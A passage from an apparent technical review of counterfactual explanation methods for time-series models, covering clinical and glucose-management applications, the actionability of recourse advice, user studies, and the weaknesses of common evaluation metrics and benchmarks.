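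Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, carry changes forward in a latent space. Their method, TimePNS, represents each time point by several latent factors and learns how they depend on one another and on earlier factors. It sets one factor at one time to a reference value, holds the noise terms fixed and calculates the effect on later factors, leaving earlier factors unchanged. TimePNS then decodes the series and measures how far the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops.

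The calculation uses a straight-line approximation around the original series. This is exact for the glucose equation, where it returns the factor of 0.8, but for a strongly curved relation it would become less accurate as the change gets larger. Ma and colleagues use the altered series to decide which parts of the original to highlight. Their experiments test the highlighting but not whether the altered series are realistic. A learned factor also need not correspond to anything a person could act on.

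### Diagnoses that can't be removed

Hospital records often contain diagnoses and prescriptions instead of regular readings. In *Sequential Counterfactual Inference for Temporal Clinical Data*, Cheng, Azhir and colleagues (2026) studied 2,723 patients who had had COVID-19. Within a year, 383 of them developed heart failure that was attributed to Long COVID. The other 2,340 were matched controls. The records cover 223 clinical concepts in each of three periods: before the first infection, between the first and last infections, and after the last infection but before the outcome. Each entry is 1 if the concept appears in that period and 0 otherwise.

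Cheng and colleagues divide the concepts into three classes. Fixed features are chronic diagnoses, such as diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Controllable features are abnormal laboratory results and acute conditions. Intervention features are treatments, such as insulin. A counterfactual must then satisfy three constraints:

1. A chronic diagnosis, once present, stays present in every later period.
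2. Any other change must be traceable to an earlier or simultaneous intervention through a graph of dependencies.
3. The final period must have more than a minimum probability given the earlier periods and the interventions.

The graph links one feature to a later one if having the first at least doubles the risk of the second. Cheng and colleagues add some links from clinical knowledge, such as one from insulin to normal glucose. To generate a counterfactual, their algorithm adds a treatment to the record. It then draws the features of the middle period from their estimated probabilities, and after that the features of the last period. Finally, it restores any chronic diagnosis that the draws removed and runs the classifier on the result.

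These draws replace the abduction step. The algorithm doesn't hold the patient's noise terms fixed, so it would produce a different future even if the treatment had no effect. A change in the prediction may therefore come from the draw rather than the treatment.

Cheng and colleagues report that 1,561 patients (57.3 per cent) had at least one violation. Violations of the first constraint occurred for 1,481 patients (54.4 per cent) and violations of the second for 328 (12.0 per cent), with some patients in both groups. Cheng and colleagues did not count violations of the third.

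| Feature in the last period | Patients | Counted as violations | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 1,172 | 1,120 (96%) | Diagnosed before infection |
| Type 2 diabetes | 869 | 834 (96%) | Diagnosed before infection |
| Chronic kidney disease | 395 | 346 (88%) | Diagnosed before infection |
| High glucose | 333 | 202 (61%) | No insulin before infection |
| Acute kidney injury | 232 | 155 (67%) | No ACE inhibitor before infection |

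These figures come from the patients' records, and Cheng and colleagues did not run DiCE or any other counterfactual method for tables. A patient with diabetes in the first and last periods counts as a violation because a counterfactual that removed the later diagnosis would be impossible. A method might reverse the prediction without changing that diagnosis, and a user of DiCE could hold the column constant. So the 57.3 per cent is the share of patients for whom such an error is possible, and it does not measure how many counterfactuals contain one.

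The second constraint is also stricter than medically necessary. Insulin is the only treatment it allows for lowering glucose, so a counterfactual in which diet or another drug lowered glucose would violate it.

Real records often break the first constraint as well. Of the 913 patients with chronic kidney disease before infection, only 346 have the diagnosis again in the last period. The other 567 presumably still had the disease, but nobody entered the code again. The diagnosis recurs for 67 per cent of patients with diabetes and 52 per cent of those with hypertension. The constraint holds for the diseases but not for the codes, which the classifier learned from. When the algorithm fills in the missing diagnoses, it changes the input for a reason unrelated to the treatment, and this may change the prediction.

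Cheng and colleagues state that their graph records associations, which may or may not be causal. In their data on patients with diabetes before infection, 19.3 per cent of those on insulin had high glucose in the last period, compared with 13.9 per cent of the rest. Doctors prescribe insulin to sicker patients, and 52 per cent of those on insulin had chronic kidney disease, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading the difference in glucose as harm from insulin, but their formula estimates the probability of a later feature by counting patients with a given history and treatment. Applied to these two groups, it would predict that adding insulin makes high glucose more likely.

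Their example of a change that carries forward is also weak at its second step. Chronic kidney disease more than doubles the risk of later acute kidney injury, from 3.0 to 6.8 per cent. Heart failure then follows in 16.4 per cent of patients with acute kidney injury and 13.8 per cent of those without. This relative risk of 1.19 is well below the threshold of 2 for a link in the graph, and because only 232 patients had acute kidney injury, chance could easily explain the difference.

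### Estimating the outcome of another treatment

A separate line of research, like some of the diffusion work mentioned earlier, estimates what would have happened to a patient under another treatment. Such an estimate is correct only if patients would respond that way, whereas an explanation of a classifier can be correct even if the classifier is wrong about medicine.

The main obstacle is time-dependent confounding, which *CAETC* (Nguyen, Robles-Granda and Varshney, 2026) describes as arising when the variables that influence treatment also respond to earlier treatment. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor when blood pressure is low. Patients who receive it at hour 2 were already worse off, so a fair comparison has to adjust for their blood pressure at that hour. But that pressure partly reflects the drug they received at hour 1, and adjusting for it in the usual way removes some of the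 first dose's effect from the estimate.

One remedy, from epidemiology, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their history. If 80 per cent of patients with a certain history receive the drug, each untreated patient counts five times and each treated patient 1.25 times. The estimates become unstable when a few patients have very large weights. Several neural networks instead learn a summary of the history that can't be used to predict the next treatment. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this can discard information needed to predict the outcome, so they also train their network to reconstruct the patient's current state from the summary.

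Alinezhad, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Outcome Distributions in Longitudinal Data*, use a diffusion model that takes a patient's history and a treatment plan and generates many possible futures. They name three assumptions:

- **Sequential ignorability:** among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would respond. This fails if a doctor acts on something that the record leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks.
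- **Consistency:** the recorded outcome is the outcome of the treatment that the patient actually received. If "fluids" covers very different doses, it isn't clear which treatment the estimate concerns.
- **Positivity:** every patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. If everyone with a systolic pressure below 60 gets the drug, the data can't show what happens to such patients without it.

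Nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments, so Alinezhad and colleagues test their model on simulated tumours, for which they can compute both outcomes. The model's predicted distributions of outcomes were 15 to 30 per cent closer to the truth than those of earlier methods. In the simulator, treatment depends on the tumour's recent size, which is one of the model's inputs, so the first assumption holds by design and the test can't show whether it holds in a hospital.

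Such a model could supply the step that Chukwu and colleagues ask for. Given the first 24 hours of a patient's record and a proposed treatment, it would generate, say, 100 versions of the next 24 hours, and the classifier would score each one. The result would be the share of versions in which the prediction changes, such as 70 of the 100, whereas the methods above usually return a single series. A changed prediction would still not mean a healthier patient. If the classifier had learned that nurses take readings more often when they are worried, taking fewer readings could lower the predicted risk without improving the patient's health.

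## Which changes can the person concerned make?

A person can't change values that have already been recorded, so a counterfactual for a recorded series is useful as advice only if the changes that would have worked then will also work in the future.

### From last week's meal to next week's

That holds only if the action's effect on the inputs, the other influences on them, and the classifier all stay the same. In the earlier glucose example, the classifier flags a record if three readings after a meal average more than 176, and eating 43.4 g of carbohydrate instead of 50 g would have prevented this. The 43.4 g figure depends on that day's noise terms, and tomorrow's will be different and are not yet known.

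Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. If the person starts from the same glucose level tomorrow and eats 43.4 g, the average of the three readings has a mean of 177 and a standard deviation of about 11. The advice then works on slightly fewer than half of these days. For it to work on nine days in ten, the meal can contain only about 34 g, so the person has to cut 16 g instead of 6.6 g.

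De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, treat every action as taking effect at a later time, since even a willing loan applicant needs years to get a degree. They prove that nobody can work out one person's exact counterfactual at that later time unless the noise terms never vary. One can still look for an action that works on average for people in the same position. The action that is best today remains the best later if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and correlations don't drift, and if the classifier stays fixed and gives no two inputs the same score.

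Many processes drift. Suppose the constant in the glucose equation rises by 1 each week because a drug is losing its effect. The 34 g meal works on nine days in ten at first, but on only about five in ten after eight weeks. De Toni and colleagues prove that any fixed safety margin will eventually be too small for some trend. In their simulations, existing methods, including those with a safety margin, succeeded less often under stronger trends. Asking for new advice later doesn't fully solve this, because the new action also takes time.

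One algorithm samples states that the person might be in when the action takes effect. It then repeatedly adjusts the action for the sampled state where the action works least well, until the action works in all of them. The algorithm needs a model of how the inputs will develop.

With time series, a later prediction may still use some of the old readings, which nobody can change. If a classifier uses the last 48 hours of readings and the next prediction is due in 12 hours, 36 hours of its input have already been recorded. A counterfactual meant as advice should keep those 36 hours as recorded and change only the remaining 12.

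### Actions and measured responses

Even in those 12 hours, people can set only some of the channels directly. The others record how a body or a machine responds.

| Setting | Who acts | Channels that record actions | Channels that record responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Patient | Meals, insulin doses, exercise | Glucose |
| Heart monitoring | Patient or cardiologist | Walking, medication | ECG, heart rate |
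| Intensive care | Hospital staff | Fluids, drugs, ventilator settings | Blood pressure, oxygen saturation |
| Factory machine | Operator | Speed, load, lubrication | Vibration, temperature |

A counterfactual that changes only responses does not show the person what to do. To produce advice, the search should vary the action channels and calculate the responses from them. This is impossible if the record contains only an ECG, because every column is a response.

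Whether a channel counts as an action can depend on the person. Insulin is an action for someone who injects it. For someone using an automated pump, part of the recorded insulin is a response, because the pump adjusts the dose as glucose changes.

### Meals, insulin and waiting

In *GlyTwin*, Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues (2025) built a counterfactual method around actions that people with type 1 diabetes can take. They collected about 26 days of data from each of 50 patients who used the same models of automated insulin pump and glucose sensor. After cleaning the data, they had 2,672 meals, each described by eleven summary features. A neural network uses these features to predict whether glucose will rise too high after the meal, and is right about 83 per cent of the time.

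GlyTwin can change four of the eleven features:

- the carbohydrate in the meal, in steps of 5 g
- the bolus (the insulin taken around the meal), in steps of half a unit
- the time between bolus and meal, in steps of 5 minutes
- glucose before the meal, in steps of 10 mg/dL.

Each patient has individual limits for the first three. Glucose before the meal has to stay between 100 and 170 for everyone.

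GlyTwin changes one feature by one step at a time. For each feature, it measures how much a small change affects the predicted probability of normal glucose, scales this effect to at most 1, and adds two preference weights between 0 and 1, one from the doctor and one from the patient. It then moves the feature with the highest total in the direction that raises this probability. The search stops changing a feature that reaches its limit, and normally ends once the probability reaches 0.6.

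The weights can count for more than the effect on the prediction. In one test, the two weights added up to 1.9 each for the size and timing of the bolus, 0.7 for glucose before the meal and 0.1 for carbohydrate. The scaled effect adds at most 1, so the search never changes carbohydrate until both bolus features have reached their limits. A weight of zero doesn't forbid a change, so if a patient refuses to eat less, carbohydrate has to be removed from the list of features the search can change.

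Arefeen and colleagues compared two versions of GlyTwin with DiCE and three other methods. One version can move the bolus earlier or later, and the other only earlier. They checked the counterfactuals against a separate classifier (XGBoost), the outcomes of the seven most similar past meals, and LoopInsighT1, a simulator of how the body handles insulin and carbohydrate. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of counterfactuals that passed each check.

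| Method | XGBoost | Similar meals | Simulator | Features changed | Fixed features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlyTwin, earlier or later | 86 | 87 | 90 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GlyTwin, earlier only | 86 | 84 | 87 | 2.3 | 0 |
| DiCE | 85 | 83 | 86 | 1.7 | 0 |
| NICE | 79 | 84 | 84 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| CFNOW | 70 | 56 | 77 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Optbinning | 20 | 17 | 44 | 3.1 | 0 |

DiCE does almost as well as GlyTwin and changes fewer features. In the simulator, the gap between them is about 5 meals out of 130 for the better version of GlyTwin and one meal for the version that can only move the bolus earlier. CFNOW, which could vary every feature, mostly changed A1C. A1C measures average glucose over roughly three months, so nobody can change it just before a meal. DiCE's performance therefore came mostly from a sensible choice of which features it could change. The comparison provides little evidence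 about GlyTwin's personal preferences, because every feature had the same preference weight of 1.

The simulator is the most useful of the three checks, since the other two learn from the same patients' records. But it accepts 44 per cent of Optbinning's counterfactuals, more than twice as many as XGBoost does, so some of these meals may have needed little or no change. The network has only two classes, high and normal, so it can't detect when a larger bolus might push glucose dangerously low. GlyTwin also doesn't account for insulin still active from earlier doses. Arefeen and colleagues have not tested the advice on patients.

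Some of GlyTwin's advice on timing is odd. It moved the bolus later by 5 or 10 minutes for 23 of the 130 meals, although taking insulin late is a common cause of high glucose after meals. Arefeen and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect a link with patients who had taken several doses close together. Their estimate of meal times may also contribute. They assumed that each meal began 72 minutes before glucose peaked, but this interval varies between meals with a standard deviation of 23 minutes, more than twice the longest delay GlyTwin proposed. Estimating meal times this way also means that they calculated one of the "actions" from the glucose response.

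Glucose before the meal isn't an action. Arefeen and colleagues interpret a lower value as waiting to eat until glucose has fallen, which people can do. But the counterfactual doesn't specify how long to wait or include the other effects of waiting.

In one of GlyTwin's examples, a woman of 69 has a glucose level of 149 before her meal, rising by 0.91 every five minutes. GlyTwin advises her to eat 10 g less and wait for her glucose to drop, but nothing in her record suggests that it is about to. GlyTwin keeps the rate of change fixed, so in the counterfactual her glucose is lower but still rising at the same rate. If waiting had worked, it would have been falling. If she has already taken her insulin, waiting also lengthens the time between bolus and meal. DiCE has the same difficulty when it varies the glucose level. A better search would vary the waiting time and use it to predict the glucose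 level, its slope and the time between bolus and meal.

### DiCE on meals and activity

*GlucoLens* (Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) uses DiCE with summary features of data from ten employees. They wore a glucose monitor and a motion sensor for five weeks, ate delivered lunches on working days, and kept food and work logs. The features include nutrients, glucose readings from the previous night and that morning, and minutes spent sitting, standing and stepping before lunch. A random forest uses these to predict whether glucose will go too high after lunch.

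For one lunch where the model predicted high glucose, DiCE found three ways to change the prediction. Two add fibre to the meal, and one of these adds a large amount along with more cholesterol. The third keeps the meal the same and adds a lot of stepping. These changes are much easier to act on than a new glucose curve, and the person can choose among them, which was the original purpose of DiCE's diversity term.

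These changes are not all available at the same moment, though. Someone about to eat can still pick a lunch with more fibre, but the extra stepping had to happen earlier in the day. It also has to replace something else, such as sitting or sleep, and the counterfactual leaves the other activity times unchanged.

Mamun and colleagues also ran DiCE in reverse, from a normal prediction to a high one. Two of those counterfactuals combine more sitting with higher fasting glucose and higher recent readings. These are reasonable accounts of what the model responds to, but the person could directly avoid only the sitting.

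The model behind this advice is weak. It was trained on fewer than 150 lunches and had an accuracy of 74 per cent and an F1 score of 0.55. Mamun and colleagues asked participants to stand more for two weeks and move more for another two, in random order, but they did not test whether following a counterfactual lowers glucose.

### What other people have changed

Someone has to decide which features count as actions and how far each can move. Asemota and Hooker, whose hospital experiment showed how often DiCE changes things that never change in practice, propose learning this from records of the same people at two times. If Dᵢ is the change in person i between the two, the longitudinal distance of a counterfactual x′ from the original x is

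average of ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖ over the s people whose changes are most similar

The distance divides each feature by its typical change over time, much as Wachter and colleagues divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD). It compares whole sets of changes, so if some people have cut carbohydrate and others have walked more, but nobody has done both, a counterfactual that combines the two is further from the recorded changes than one that makes either change alone.

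Asemota and Hooker used this distance in a genetic search and compared it with a search that minimises ordinary distance and the number of changed features. They took census data on income and simulated how people's lives might change over one to ten years. For predicting an income above $30,000, 90 per cent of the longitudinal counterfactuals were valid, compared with 96 per cent of the ordinary ones. For $50,000, which fewer people earn, the figures were 53 and 93 per cent, and 22 per cent of people got no valid longitudinal counterfactual.

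The ordinary search often succeeded by changing fixed traits. In one counterfactual for a single Black woman of 33, it changed her to white, married and a "husband", but left her female. In the $50,000 task, 84 per cent of the ordinary search's counterfactuals altered a trait that the simulation held fixed, compared with none from the longitudinal search. The longitudinal result largely follows from the design, because the simulated histories contained no such changes to copy.

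As in the hospital experiment, the measure doesn't separate deliberate changes from others. It also compares changes without checking whether the people are similar, so a runner who adds 5,000 steps a day makes the same change look achievable for someone recovering from a hip operation. One could count only changes by people with a similar starting record, and Asemota and Hooker suggest that future work take the person's present features into account. For a time series, one would also need to compare changes over the same length of time, since what someone achieved in a month is little evidence of what a person can achieve by tomorrow.

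### Changing a forecast

A forecasting model predicts future values instead of a class, so a counterfactual describes what would have to differ for the forecast to be more favourable. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) introduced ForecastCF, which searches for a counterfactual separately for each series. In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) train one network to generate counterfactuals for any series in a dataset.

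The user sets a lower and an upper limit for every step of the forecast. From the past series, its present forecast and a summary of these limits, ConTex produces two numbers for each past time point. The mask m(t), between 0 and 1, determines where to change the series, and the strength s(t) determines by how much and in which direction:

x′(t) = x(t) + m(t) · s(t)

Training penalises forecasts that fall outside the limits or far from the middle of the band, large total changes, and masks that spread over many time points. The mask can therefore show when a change matters. It concentrates on the latest readings in smooth series and covers more of the past in noisy ones.

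Voets and colleagues tested ConTex with four forecasting models on four datasets. The table shows the results for one model, N-HiTS. "Shift" moves the whole past series up or down by a constant amount, and "real series" retrieves a suitable series from the training data.

| Dataset | Forecast steps within the limits: ForecastCF / shift / real series / ConTex | Readings unchanged: ForecastCF / ConTex | Distance from original: ForecastCF / ConTex |
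|---|---|---|---|
| NN5 | 52% / 65% / 91% / 97% | 37% / 45% | 4.1 / 16.0 |
| Electricity | 76% / 86% / 86% / 94% | 28% / 77% | 14.2 / 20.3 |
| Tourism | 48% / 68% / 85% / 76% | 31% / 52% | 7.5 / 11.1 |
| M4 | 85% / 100% / 100% / 100% | 69% / 98% | 0.4 / 0.7 |

ConTex beat ForecastCF on this measure of validity in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, and left more readings unchanged in 14 of them. Its changes were larger in total, but ForecastCF's smaller changes often failed to move the forecast far enough. The simple shift often failed in the same way, though it still beat ForecastCF in every combination. Once trained, ConTex takes 0.007 seconds per series, compared with 32 to 108 seconds for ForecastCF on NN5.

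Voets and colleagues present these changes as interventions that guide decisions. But ConTex edits the past values of the series it forecasts, and it has no separate channel for actions. Suppose a grid operator wants a lower peak tomorrow. The counterfactual might lower demand over the last few hours, which the operator can no longer change. Even if the operator had got customers to use less power then, some would have put off their laundry until tomorrow. The forecast would fall because the model projects the low demand forward, while actual demand would rise.

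Some forecasting models, such as the Temporal Fusion Transformer mentioned by Voets and colleagues, also take inputs that are known in advance. If those inputs included planned electricity prices, a search could keep the recorded past fixed and vary only next week's prices. The counterfactual would then show what to change and when, although its effect would still depend on whether the model had learned how customers respond to price changes. ConTex doesn't enforce plausibility either, which Voets and colleagues list as a limitation.

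### Is a counterfactual the right form of advice?

A method can get the actions right and still give poor advice, because it has little information about the person's circumstances. Chukwu and colleagues want researchers to establish who the user is, what that user can act on and in what setting before choosing a method, and to design recourse with users. They point to an evaluation framework from recommender-systems research that covers people's experience, personal characteristics and situation as well as the system itself. Their own experiment tests how robust counterfactuals are to noise, not how people use them. They also doubt that counterfactuals are suitable for recourse.

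*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) provides the best evidence for that doubt. Participants played career counsellors to students whom an algorithm had turned down for an internship. They read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before applying again, aiming to get the student accepted as soon as possible. The algorithm had no data on when the college offered each course. In some cases the timetable suited the courses in the explanation, and in others it made them slow to complete.

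In the first experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others reason codes, a plain list of the features that counted most against the student. Students were accepted about equally often with either kind of letter. But when the timetable clashed with the explanation, students whose counsellors had seen a counterfactual got in later. Most participants with counterfactuals concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with reason codes more often also considered speed.

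A second experiment added each feature's relative importance to the list, which made no significant difference. In the third, participants saw two counterfactuals. Acceptance rose above the level for reason codes, but students were still accepted later when the timetable clashed. Participants liked reason codes least in every experiment, so asking them which explanation they preferred would have given the wrong answer about which one got students accepted sooner.

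Participants in the task planned courses for somebody else and didn't work with time series, but the same difficulty could easily arise with glucose. An app may have no record that a patient's lunch break is too short to wait for a reading to fall. A list showing that the size and timing of the bolus mattered most would let the patient look for another solution, but it wouldn't give a dose, and guessing wrong about insulin is more dangerous than choosing the wrong course.

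Other user research is mixed. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites studies in which people found counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important features and preferred personal plans to generic ones. It also cites evidence that a counterfactual can be worse than such a list if it doesn't fit the user's needs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that most user studies concern tabular data and describes one in which people followed an app's advice even when it was wrong.

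*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21 per cent of studies tested a counterfactual method with users, and 7 per cent used such tests to compare methods. Arefeen and colleagues plan to start by having clinicians judge GlyTwin's advice on past records. If that goes well, a few patients will follow the advice under supervision, and a larger trial will then measure how long patients' glucose stays in range.

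## How can plausibility and actionability be measured?

Few papers test counterfactuals with users, so most evaluations rely on formulas. The table lists the usual metrics, each with a case where its score is misleading. In the formulas, x is the original series, x′ is the counterfactual, sums run over all readings, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance.

| Property | Metric | Formula | Misleading case |
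|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Prediction flips | share of counterfactuals that f puts in the chosen class | A series far outside the data flips the prediction |
| Proximity | L1 distance | Σ \|x′ − x\| | A steady fall and a zigzag with the same changes score the same |
| Proximity | L2 distance | √Σ (x′ − x)² | One shifted segment and noise throughout can score the same |
| Sparsity | Changed points | number of readings with \|x′ − x\| above a tolerance | Invisible changes count in full |
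| Sparsity | Changed segments | number of unbroken runs of changed readings | Replacing the whole series counts as one |
| Plausibility | DTW to neighbours | average, over k real series of the chosen class, of the cheapest alignment's cost | A morning rush hour moved to 3 a.m. costs almost nothing |
| Plausibility | Isolation forest | 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of random cuts needed to isolate x′ and c is a typical number | Two ordinary values that cannot occur together |
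| Plausibility | Local outlier factor (LOF) | average density around the neighbours of x′ / density around x′ | One spike in a long series |
| Plausibility | One-class SVM | Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖²) − ρ, negative for outliers | A real series can fall outside the boundary |
| Plausibility | Reconstruction error | ‖x′ − G(E(x′))‖², with encoder E and decoder G | A smooth series of impossible size |

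### How good scores arise from bad counterfactuals

High validity can be a sign that counterfactuals are implausible. In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) examined which classes counterfactuals can reach from each starting class in a six-class hand-movement task. Methods that copy real data failed for some pairs of classes. Gradient-based methods reached almost any class, but did so by leaving the region where real series lie. Zaidi and colleagues also report that the pairs the classifier separates best tend to be the hardest to move between, but the correlation is only −0.37 over 15 pairs and could easily be due to chance.

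Some libraries replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one. TSCFEval (Zamith Santos, Andrade Lira and colleagues, 2026), the library whose version of Glacier appeared earlier, uses soft validity. Its *Evaluator Module* defines this as the average rise in the chosen class's probability. A counterfactual that raises this probability from 0.05 to 0.49 scores 0.44 without changing the prediction, while one that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 changes the prediction but scores only 0.10.

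The number of readings counted as changed depends heavily on the tolerance, the size below which a change is ignored. Kan and colleagues show a Wachter-style counterfactual for GunPoint that changes all 150 readings, though only two of the changes are visible in a plot. Ignoring changes smaller than 0.25 per cent of the series' range reduces the share of readings counted as changed from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent. They then undo the small changes and run the classifier again. If the prediction reverts, the plot is misleading, because the visible changes alone are not enough to change the prediction.

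Counting changed segments can also miss changes. Chukwu and colleagues divide the series into ten equal segments and compare each segment's average with that of the same segment in the original. If one reading in a segment rises by 20 and the next falls by 20, the average stays the same and the segment counts as unchanged.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) tolerates shifts in time, which suits heartbeats but not data tied to the time of day, such as traffic. With several channels, TSCFEval's DTW distance aligns each channel separately and averages the results. Because the channels are aligned separately, a record in which blood pressure rises five hours before a drug is given can be at distance zero from one in which it rises five hours after. A good DTW score also means little if the counterfactual search was designed to minimise DTW distance, for example by using soft-DTW.

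The outlier detectors work less well on longer records. An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of randomly chosen columns. With scikit-learn's defaults, each path through a tree has at most eight cuts. In a record with 288 columns, only about one path in 1,500 uses both the systolic and the diastolic pressure of a given hour, so the forest will probably miss a diastolic reading higher than the systolic one.

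The local outlier factor can miss a large spike in a single reading. The factor is about 1 for an ordinary series, and scikit-learn's default cut-off is 1.5. Suppose similar patients' records each have 288 readings of one vital sign, scattered independently around the same curve with a standard deviation of 5. The Euclidean distance between two such records is typically √(288 · 2 · 25) = 120. Adding 40 to one reading in a record increases its distance from the others to about 126, so its factor rises only to about 1.05.

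The ν setting of a one-class SVM limits the share of training series that fall outside its boundary. The default in scikit-learn is 0.5, so up to about half of the training series may count as outliers. An outlier rate of 40 per cent for counterfactuals is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for real series.

Reconstruction error has the opposite problem, since it is low for any series the decoder can produce. The one-number autoencoder from earlier generated an impossible series with readings around 100, and it reconstructs that series almost perfectly.

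Kan and colleagues measure distances between the classifier's internal representations of series, rather than between the raw series. They average the squared distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest training series, then divide by the same average for real series. A score near 1 is typical of real data. But if the classifier ignores temperature, an impossible body temperature such as −40 degrees won't affect the score.

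### A spike and a smooth shift

The five correlated readings from earlier show how much the choice of metric matters. The original series is 0 throughout, and the middle reading must rise by 2. The spike is (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and the smooth shift is (1.62, 1.8, 2, 1.8, 1.62). The neighbour in the DTW row, (1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 1.7, 1.4), is an invented but typical series of the chosen class. The reconstruction error again comes from the one-number autoencoder.

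| Metric (lower is better) | Spike | Smooth shift | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 2 | 8.84 | Spike |
| L2 distance | 2 | 3.97 | Spike |
| Changed points | 1 | 5 | Spike |
| Changed segments | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| DTW to the neighbour | 6.4 | 0.74 | Smooth shift |
| Reconstruction error | 3.13 | 0.04 | Smooth shift |
| D² | 38.1 | 4 | Smooth shift |

Both edits change the prediction. The spike would look better in a paper that reported only validity, distance and changed points, while the smooth shift would look better in one that reported only the last three rows.

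### Scores for actionability

Actionability has no comparable set of standard metrics. None of TSCFEval's eleven metrics tests whether anyone could bring a counterfactual about. The closest in name is controllability, which measures how often undoing between 10 and 50 per cent of the changes restores the original prediction, with higher scores counted as better. A counterfactual barely past the decision boundary will tend to score well, even though small errors in carrying it out would also restore the original prediction. The longitudinal distance described earlier comes closer to measuring actionability, but it shows what people have changed rather than what they can change on purpose.

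With a causal model, one could measure the gap between the counterfactual and the nearest result of any available action:

gap = minimum over available actions A of the L1 distance between X′ and X_A

In the glucose example, the person can choose how much to eat at each hour. The series produced by the smaller meal has a gap of zero. The series that lowers only the second reading has a gap of 32, which equals its distance from the recorded series, so no change in diet would bring the readings closer to it than they already are. The series that lowers only the first reading also has a gap of zero, even though it requires more changes in what the person eats, so the effort an action takes needs to be reported alongside the gap.

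### Noise and small margins

A search that minimises distance stops at the edge of the chosen class, because going further would increase the distance without changing the prediction. Suppose the model is linear, the counterfactual lies a distance m past the boundary, and each reading gets independent noise with standard deviation s. The prediction then stays the same with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At m = 0, this probability is one half for any amount of noise. An original series at distance 2 from the boundary keeps its class 95 per cent of the time even when s = 1.2. For a counterfactual to keep its class as often when s = 0.4, it must go 0.67 past the boundary, which increases the total change from 2 to 2.67.

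Chukwu and colleagues tested this fragility with Native Guide, CoMTE, AB-CF and TSEvo. They used three heartbeat datasets (ECG200, ECG5000 and TwoLeadECG) and the three-channel Epilepsy dataset, for which they reported no Native Guide results. For each combination of method and dataset, they drew 100 test series at random and tried to generate a counterfactual in the next most probable class. On ECG200, AB-CF failed 40 times, Native Guide 28 times, and the other two methods 10 times each.

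They then added random noise to the valid counterfactuals and their original series. The noise's standard deviation was ε times that of the series, with ε ranging from 0 to 1.2. On ECG200, fewer than 40 per cent of the counterfactuals from TSEvo and Native Guide kept their prediction at ε = 0.4, while more than 65 per cent of the originals kept theirs even at ε = 1.2. The share of counterfactuals that kept their prediction also fell quickly for AB-CF, but gradually for CoMTE.

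The next table shows the ECG200 counterfactuals before any noise is added. In each cell, the first figure is for counterfactuals that move to class 1 and the second is for those that move to class 0.

| Method | Total absolute change | Readings unchanged | Confidence compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSEvo | 9.5 / 20.1 | 85% / 67% | −0.37 / −0.45 |
| Native Guide | 16.9 / 19.7 | 64% / 51% | −0.22 / −0.29 |
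| AB-CF | 17.3 / 38.2 | 67% / 31% | −0.19 / −0.19 |
| CoMTE | 44.0 / 40.7 | 0% / 0% | +0.05 / −0.01 |

TSEvo's counterfactuals were near the boundary. No probability exceeds 1, so a drop of 0.45 means that those moving to class 0 had an average confidence of at most 0.55.

CoMTE gains stability by giving up sparsity and proximity. It copies whole channels, and ECG200 has only one, so it returns a complete heartbeat from the training data. That heartbeat is well inside its class, but it doesn't show which part of the original mattered to the prediction. CoMTE also aims for a higher target-class probability, with a default of 0.95 in TSCFEval's *Counterfactuals Module*, compared with 0.5 for CELS and the blending version of Native Guide. A fairer comparison would set the same target for every method, since a higher target requires larger changes, as it did for CONFETTI.

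Small margins can't fully explain the ECG200 result, because about half the counterfactuals near a flat boundary should keep their prediction under noise. The direction of the class change may explain the rest. 62 of TSEvo's 90 valid counterfactuals and 46 of Native Guide's 72 moved from class 1 to class 0, and Chukwu and colleagues found that noise made the classifier more confident in class 1 for these two methods. If heavy noise pushed every series into class 1, 31 per cent of TSEvo's counterfactuals and 69 per cent of their originals would keep their prediction, as would 36 and 64 per cent for Native Guide. These figures are close to the reported results, so part of the gap may come from how this classifier responds to noise. CoMTE's counterfactuals have the same 62–28 split as TSEvo's but lost validity more slowly as noise increased, so the margin matters too.

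The noise is also unlike most errors in carrying out advice. At ε = 0.4 it has 16 per cent of the variance of the heartbeat, and because it is independent at each time point, it adds many small spikes. Eating 40 g of carbohydrate instead of a planned 34 g, for example, shifts the whole later glucose curve smoothly. Testing for that kind of error requires varying the action and recalculating the readings.

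### Benchmarks and shared libraries

Kan and colleagues published the first systematic benchmark of these methods in 2024. They compared a Wachter-style search, TSEvo, Native Guide, CoMTE and SETS with a baseline that returns the nearest unlike neighbour unchanged. Earlier papers had often used five to ten datasets and a single classifier.

No method was best on every metric. The Wachter-style search did well on total change but often made abrupt edits. The baseline was the most plausible, as expected, because it uses a real series. With one classifier, the baseline also had the smallest maximum change at any time point, even though it replaces the entire series. Kan and colleagues recommend methods that copy real data when people need to understand the result, and the Wachter-style search or TSEvo for finding the decision boundary and exposing spurious features. The benchmark predates many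 of the methods described above, including CONFETTI, ConceptCF and the soft-DTW search.

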